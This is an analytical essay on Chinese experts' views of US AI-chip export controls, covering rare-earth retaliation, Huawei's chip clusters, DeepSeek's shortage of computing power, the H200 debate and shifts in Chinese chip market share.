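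Beijing, by contrast, put new limits on exports of advanced battery technology in July to protect China's lead, while relaxing its controls on rare earths, according to Caixin Global.

Yao's argument also works much better for cars than for chips. Chinese carmakers have technology that foreigners want, so China can choose to be generous. In advanced chips, China is the buyer, and its openness doesn't help if the seller's government forbids the sale. His hopes for Europe face the same problem, because the Dutch government restricts ASML's exports of its best machines to China. Lu replied to people who feared that self-reliance would speed up decoupling that decoupling was good for nobody, but that China would suffer more blows the more it backed down.

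### Retaliation with rare earths or market access

Despite his interest in openness, Yao told Guancha that China should fight back if the United States kept tightening its technology embargo. "We could, for instance, ban the export of rare earths to the US," he said. He intended the threat to deter further controls, and China had not yet imposed such a ban.

China began to restrict rare earths in April 2025, and by July Washington had reversed its decision on the H20. Rhodium Group saw the reversal as an implicit acknowledgement that Chinese pressure, including licences for raw materials, had worked, although MOFCOM suggested that the chip was never part of the bargain. A clearer exchange followed that autumn. On 29 September the US Commerce Department extended its restrictions to companies at least half-owned by blacklisted ones. Ten days later MOFCOM announced several new export controls,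 including rules for certain rare-earth goods outside China, as the trade specialist Cui Fan (2025) recounts in *Chinese Top Trade Expert*. By the end of October each side had agreed to suspend its new measures for a year, according to the Washington research institute ICAS (2025).

This partly supports Yao's idea of using rare earths as a deterrent. The truce removed a recent American rule but left the main chip controls in place. China also kept some leverage, because the suspension did not cover its April controls on rare earths, as China Briefing's *How Will China’s Rare Earth Export Controls Impact Industries and Businesses?* (2025) explains. In *Yao Yang on China’s Leverage in the US Trade War (Part 3)*, ahead of the October summit between Trump and Xi, Yao considered rare earths as one part of a possible deal, along with digital services and foreign investment.

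Each time China uses rare-earth export controls, it gives other countries a reason to reduce their dependence on Chinese supply. After the October announcement, the United States and its allies, including Canada, sped up their search for other suppliers, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *China’s New Rare-Earth Controls Send Shockwaves Through Global Supply Chains*. US chip controls produced the same reaction in China. New mines and processing plants will take years to build, so the threat is probably strongest now and will weaken over time.

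Lu preferred to use China's market as leverage. He argued that China should respond to American control of the chip supply by controlling demand, and that any foreign company that carried out American sanctions should face government scrutiny when it sold in China. If ASML withheld its most advanced machines, for example, Beijing could ban the older ones that brought in most of the company's revenue. In the csloh interview, he said that if Nvidia stopped selling China its best chips, China could ban its low-end and mid-range ones. Either ban would also leave more customers for Chinese companies. Lu claimed that Nvidia and Qualcomm earned more than 70% of their revenue in China, but he gave no source, and the figure is far too high for Nvidia.

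A ban would also punish the Americans most likely to lobby for China. The economist Fan Gang, a former adviser to China's central bank, made this objection during Trump's first term, before the chip controls existed. Frank Tang reported in the *South China Morning Post* that Fan called business "the only voice" in the United States that might speak for China, and warned that Beijing might really lose the trade war if it targeted American companies. Nvidia's later behaviour supports his argument, since Rhodium Group names the company's persuasion as one reason Trump relented on the H20.

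In the interview, Lu complained that the Chinese government couldn't make up its mind. It has since moved much closer to his position by issuing notices against the H20 and rationing the H200, though it still lets companies buy some Nvidia chips. Its retaliation elsewhere has also been selective. Fortune (2026) reported that the Chinese sanctions of August 2026 targeted six American entities and came with case-by-case reviews of exports of drones and their key parts. The ministry said it was acting with restraint and threatened more measures if Washington went further.

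### Zichen Wang's own opinions

Wang has expressed his own views mainly on the trade war. In the April round-up, he said he had told an audience at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, that Beijing would not back down over tariffs.

Wang gave a more detailed argument after the US-China talks in Madrid in September 2025. Most Western reports described the result as a framework for the sale of TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Pekingnology's *Beijing trades TikTok for lifting investment barriers from Washington*, a first-person analysis evidently by Wang, points out that the Chinese statement also covered lower investment barriers and economic and trade cooperation. Li Chenggang, a Chinese negotiator, had also said that the Americans were willing to reduce investment barriers. Wang concluded that Beijing had given up TikTok in return for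 lower barriers. He rejected *The Wall Street Journal*'s suggestion that China had conceded mainly to secure a visit from Trump, because he doubted that Beijing would trade something so concrete for a mere possibility.

Wang was right about the wording of the Chinese statement, but his evidence did not fully support his conclusion. He quoted the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that China had got "the promise of things that won't happen rather than taking things off". Wang took this as confirmation that Washington had promised something. But his headline says Beijing got an agreement to lift existing barriers, and Bessent's remark suggests it did not.

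Wang also took part in ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, a written discussion among several specialists published on 30 September. One contribution is very probably his, because it interprets the Madrid framework the same way and uses the same quotation from Bessent. This time the author asked whether Bessent had promised "a sort of ceasefire", which fits the quotation better. The author hardly mentioned chips, but distinguished TikTok, described as at most a bargaining chip for Beijing, from companies such as Huawei, which belong to the "real economy" of semiconductors and electric cars.

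The author mainly hoped that the TikTok agreement might lead to more investment in both directions. Chinese investment could help the United States rebuild its industry, and the two economies would depend on each other more when most people expected them to separate. The author presented renewed interdependence as possibly "the least bad outcome" for both countries and thought Trump might be the American leader most likely to allow it. This position is close to Yao's and has the same weakness on chips. Another contributor to the discussion observed that Bessent had signalled no American interest in Chinese investment, and saw little chance that Beijing would trust any technology deal to last long enough to justify giving up its pursuit of self-reliance.

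## What do Chinese accounts say the controls have done to Chinese AI?

Pekingnology has published very little on how Chinese AI companies have coped with the chip controls. Its two most relevant posts are translations of texts about Huawei and the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, both written before the October 2022 rule. They show the two companies' positions when the rule arrived. Chinese executives and engineers have since discussed the rule's effects at length, but in other publications.

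### High-Flyer and Huawei before the controls

In January 2025, Wang wrote on Pekingnology that there were perhaps only two first-person accounts of DeepSeek, both interviews with its founder, Liang Wenfeng. He added a June 2020 interview with Lu Zhengzhe, chief executive of High-Flyer Quant, the hedge fund that owns and finances DeepSeek. High-Flyer trained neural networks to predict share prices. Lu said it had spent nearly 200 million yuan on computing in three years, more than half of it on hardware, and had built its own supercomputing cluster. He did not expect the investment to pay off immediately.

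Liang started buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021, as Ma (2025) reported in Fortune, and launched DeepSeek two years later. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) puts DeepSeek's cluster at 10,000 A100s and suggests that the company's efficiency may partly result from this early access. The October 2022 rule restricted exports of the A100 to China, so a rival that started later could not legally have imported the same chips. Scarcity probably did not create DeepSeek either, because the 2020 interview shows that High-Flyer was already recruiting AI researchers and building clusters when it could buy any chip it could afford.

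Wang expected people to credit the state instead. He joked that both China hawks abroad and the Chinese government would now say Beijing had nurtured High-Flyer and DeepSeek, though the authorities had spent the previous year cracking down on funds like High-Flyer.

Huawei was in a much worse position. In the August 2022 memo that Pekingnology translated, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told staff to put profit and cash flow ahead of sales, close weak businesses and treat survival as the main goal until 2025. He blamed the war, COVID-19 and the "continued blockade and suppression by the United States". Wang added in brackets that US sanctions had made it extremely difficult for Huawei to secure key supplies. Huawei would neither confirm nor deny the memo, which Wang took as "basically a confirmation". If the memo is genuine, it is good evidence that earlier sanctions had hurt Huawei, but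 it cannot show the effects of the October rule because it was written before the rule was issued.

Pekingnology's later posts add little on computing power. The H20 post gives the commerce ministry's position. In an essay on investment that Pekingnology ran in August 2026, Xu Gao uses electricity as one example, writing that China generates less than 60% as much power per person as the United States and will need to invest heavily in supply as AI raises demand.

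### Ren's case for clusters

By June 2025 Ren was far more optimistic. He told *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, that Huawei's single chips were still a generation behind American ones, but that linking many of them into clusters gave usable results. Lim (2025) reported in *China can shrug off U.S. tech controls* that Ren was also counting on open-source design and on packaging, which joins several pieces of silicon closely enough to work as one chip. Ren had already reassured Xi Jinping that February about China's lack of advanced chip production, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

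Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C chips. Each is about a third as powerful as one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so together they equal roughly 128 Blackwells. Nvidia's comparable system has 72, and Global Neighbours' *China Bets on Chip Clusters to Survive U.S. Sanctions* says Huawei's has almost double the computing power. Caixin's *Huawei Bets on Chip Clusters to Rival Nvidia* (2025) projects that the CloudMatrix's successor, the Atlas 950, will have more than 8,000 chips and 6.7 times the computing power of a newer Nvidia system. Other companies have followed. At the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026, the supercomputer maker Sugon showed what China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) calls the first domestically produced cluster of 100,000 AI chips.

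Adding chips helps more with answering users than with training. When a model answers users, its speed often depends on how fast the chips can read it from memory, and Huawei's chips are fairly competitive at this. Training requires far more arithmetic, and the chips must constantly exchange results, so one slow machine can hold up thousands. Cunningham (2026) estimated in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of about three of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips in answering users, but eight to ten in training.

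Ren's approach has still produced large models. The delivery company Meituan said it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 domestic chips. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only about 48 billion at a time, which greatly reduces the computation needed. Cunningham found the claim plausible and estimated that the final run took about 33 days, though Meituan did not disclose the duration or how efficiently it used the chips. LongCat performs below the leading models. Cunningham estimated that training a model on the scale of Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, would take 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs and about five days on the same number of GB300s.

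Most Chinese developers seem to avoid this extra work when they can. Epoch AI's best guess in *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* is that these developers often use domestic chips to run models, but rarely for the long first stage of training large ones, called pre-training.

### Wei Shaojun's plan for older processes

Wei Shaojun of Tsinghua University would rather redesign the chip. He leads the chip-design branch of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, which called American chips unsafe in December 2024. In a speech on 25 November 2025, translated in full in Geopolitechs' *Top Chinese chip expert*, he said China had about a seventh as much computing power as the United States and could not rely on the most advanced manufacturing, at 5 nanometres and below. He claimed a chip with 14-nanometre logic and 18-nanometre memory could match Nvidia's 4-nanometre chips.

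An ordinary AI chip spends much of its time and energy fetching data from separate memory. Wei proposed bonding the memory directly on top of the logic, so that data travels only a tiny distance. Software would also rearrange the chip's circuits to suit each task. He claimed that a supercomputing centre built this way, capable of 10²¹ operations a second, would use 85% less energy than a conventional one and cost 57% as much.

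Wei gave no test results from a working chip. His design should help most when memory is the bottleneck, which makes the comparison with Nvidia less convincing for training. Manufacturing is another difficulty because his two processes are exactly at the thresholds of the October 2022 rule. To expand them, Chinese factories would need US licences for American tools or would have to use other equipment. Lu Feng's plan for a domestic industry starts at 28 nanometres partly for this reason.

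Still, at least one company, the Chinese start-up Dongfang Suanxin, is trying something similar. According to the Royal Australian Air Force's learning site, it has presented domestically sourced AI chips with software-defined circuits and memory stacked close to the processor.

Wei drew a much harsher political conclusion than Ren. He wanted China to "decisively abandon the U.S. technological route" and depend less on Nvidia. He considered full decoupling the worst case.

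### DeepSeek's shortage of chips

Ren sells AI chips, so he has a commercial reason to say that Chinese ones are good enough. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, who has to buy AI chips, has been consistently gloomier. According to *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*, he said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* cites minutes of an investor meeting, leaked in July 2026, that quote Liang as saying differences in talent, models and applications "can be attributed to differences in computing power resources". According to the minutes, DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies while using about a twentieth of their computing power, and had the equivalent of 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of them delivered in the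 previous two months. Liang considered Huawei's latest system comparable to Nvidia's in performance and price, and said the main problem was that Huawei could not make enough.

Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes when Yicai published them. Bloomberg then reported that DeepSeek had paused its next fundraising round and that Liang was frustrated by the leak, which suggests that the minutes are largely genuine. Liang was asking investors for money at the time, so he had some reason to stress how much computing power he lacked.

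Money had also become a problem. Liang said the largest models used about 800 billion parameters at a time, roughly ten times as many as China's best. DeepSeek could not afford to train one that size even if it spent all the new funding, more than 50 billion yuan, on computing. By his account, then, ending the export controls would not be enough for DeepSeek to catch up.

### Should China buy the H200?

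Liang's complaint is close to the main argument for buying Nvidia's H200. In *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a survey of Chinese commentary, Wang and Delach summarize that argument as saying that Chinese companies have enough ideas and engineers but too little computing power. Without better chips, they train models more slowly and can serve fewer users. The H200 would help immediately. According to Cao, in *Why Nvidia's H200 is unlikely to derail chip ambitions of China's Huawei*, it scores 15,832 on a standard measure of processing performance, higher than any Chinese chip on the market when Washington approved the H200.

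Opponents feared that Washington would reverse its policy again. The sudden halt to H20 sales in April 2025 had given Chinese companies good reason to worry, and the state newspaper *Economic Daily* argued that a temporary relaxation could not restore trust. But chips that a company already owns keep working after a ban, unless someone can switch them off remotely, as China's internet regulator feared. The risk is mainly to companies that plan to keep expanding with chips from the same supplier.

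The software argument is stronger because developers write much of their code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving it to Huawei's equivalent takes time and money. Each new purchase of Nvidia chips leads to more code that engineers will later have to move. In July 2025 *People's Daily* published an interview warning that Nvidia used CUDA to lock in its customers.

Some commentators also wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers, which need customers in order to find and fix faults in their products. Protection made less sense during the 2026 shortage, when those companies could sell everything they made. The analysts Cao interviewed saw room for both American and Chinese chips. Protection could matter more once Chinese factories catch up with demand.

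Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, cites analysts who saw Beijing's rationing of the H200 as a "middle-ground solution" that would ease the shortage of training chips while domestic companies developed better ones. Buyers would have to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. Regulators also wanted companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland but allowed shipments to Hong Kong, according to the *Financial Times* reporting in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). That may help explain the large stock that built up in Hong Kong.

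### Have the controls helped Chinese chipmakers?

People who say the controls backfired usually claim that the restrictions created a market for Chinese chips and forced Chinese developers to become more inventive. The first claim has better evidence. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia's share of China's market for data-centre AI chips fell to 34% and Huawei's reached 28%, according to figures from the research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Huawei executive Eric Xu has since said Huawei's Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's in China, but Huawei admitted that reliable figures on Nvidia's share are hard to collect.

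Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips in those six months, 44% fewer than a year earlier, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026). AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) puts Huawei's shipments at 572,000, up 86%. Nvidia's shipments therefore fell by about 530,000 chips, while Huawei's rose by about 265,000. Other Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon, made up much of the difference. These counts do not show how much computing power China gained or lost.

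US policy was only part of the reason Chinese chipmakers gained customers. Howard Lutnick said in April 2026 that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China because Beijing had not let companies buy them, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*. Some of Huawei's new customers came to it because of Chinese government policy. Huawei had announced its first Ascend chips in 2018, four years before the October 2022 rule, and China's plan for a complete chip industry was older still. The controls probably brought Chinese chipmakers customers much sooner, but those companies would have existed anyway.

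The same controls limit how many AI chips Chinese companies can make. *The Mirror Scarcity* (2026), an essay on a University of Washington site, argues that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC has enough capacity to make processors for millions of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips a year, but that high-bandwidth memory, which the US restricted in December 2024, is in short supply. The Chinese memory maker CXMT produced enough in 2025 for only about 250,000 of the chips. Huawei shipped more than twice that number in the first half of 2026, so it presumably had stockpiles or other sources of memory.

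### Have they slowed Chinese developers?

Computing shortages have affected the companies that build models. Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) reports that MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu had outages, raised prices and limited customers' use in spring 2026. Demand was partly responsible, because AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, use tens or hundreds of times as much computing as a simple chat. Caixin's *America Risks an AI Bubble While China Risks Falling Behind* (2026) notes that Chinese companies have also invested less than American ones. But they were willing to pay heavily for Nvidia's chips when they could get them, which is hard to explain if the restrictions had done them little harm.

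The argument that the controls make Chinese engineers more inventive became popular after DeepSeek's success. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggests that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because engineers were learning to use limited computing more efficiently. Meituan's LongCat provides some evidence for this. Meituan designed the model around the small memory of its domestic chips and divided the work among them in six ways. This shows that scarcity changed the design, but not that it made the model better than one trained on plentiful Nvidia chips. Engineers who spend months adapting software to weaker hardware could have spent that time on the models themselves, a drawback that Asia Society's report on the Shanghai conference also noted.

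The gap between American and Chinese models is harder to interpret. In June 2026, The Economist's *China is having another AI moment* judged that America's lead might be at its smallest in over a year. If so, the controls have not kept China far behind, though the lead might have been even smaller without them. Liang's estimate of a 12-to-18-month gap, apparently given a few weeks earlier, is less favorable to China. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, has warned that the gap may even be growing, because American companies keep their strongest models private while Chinese companies release many of theirs.
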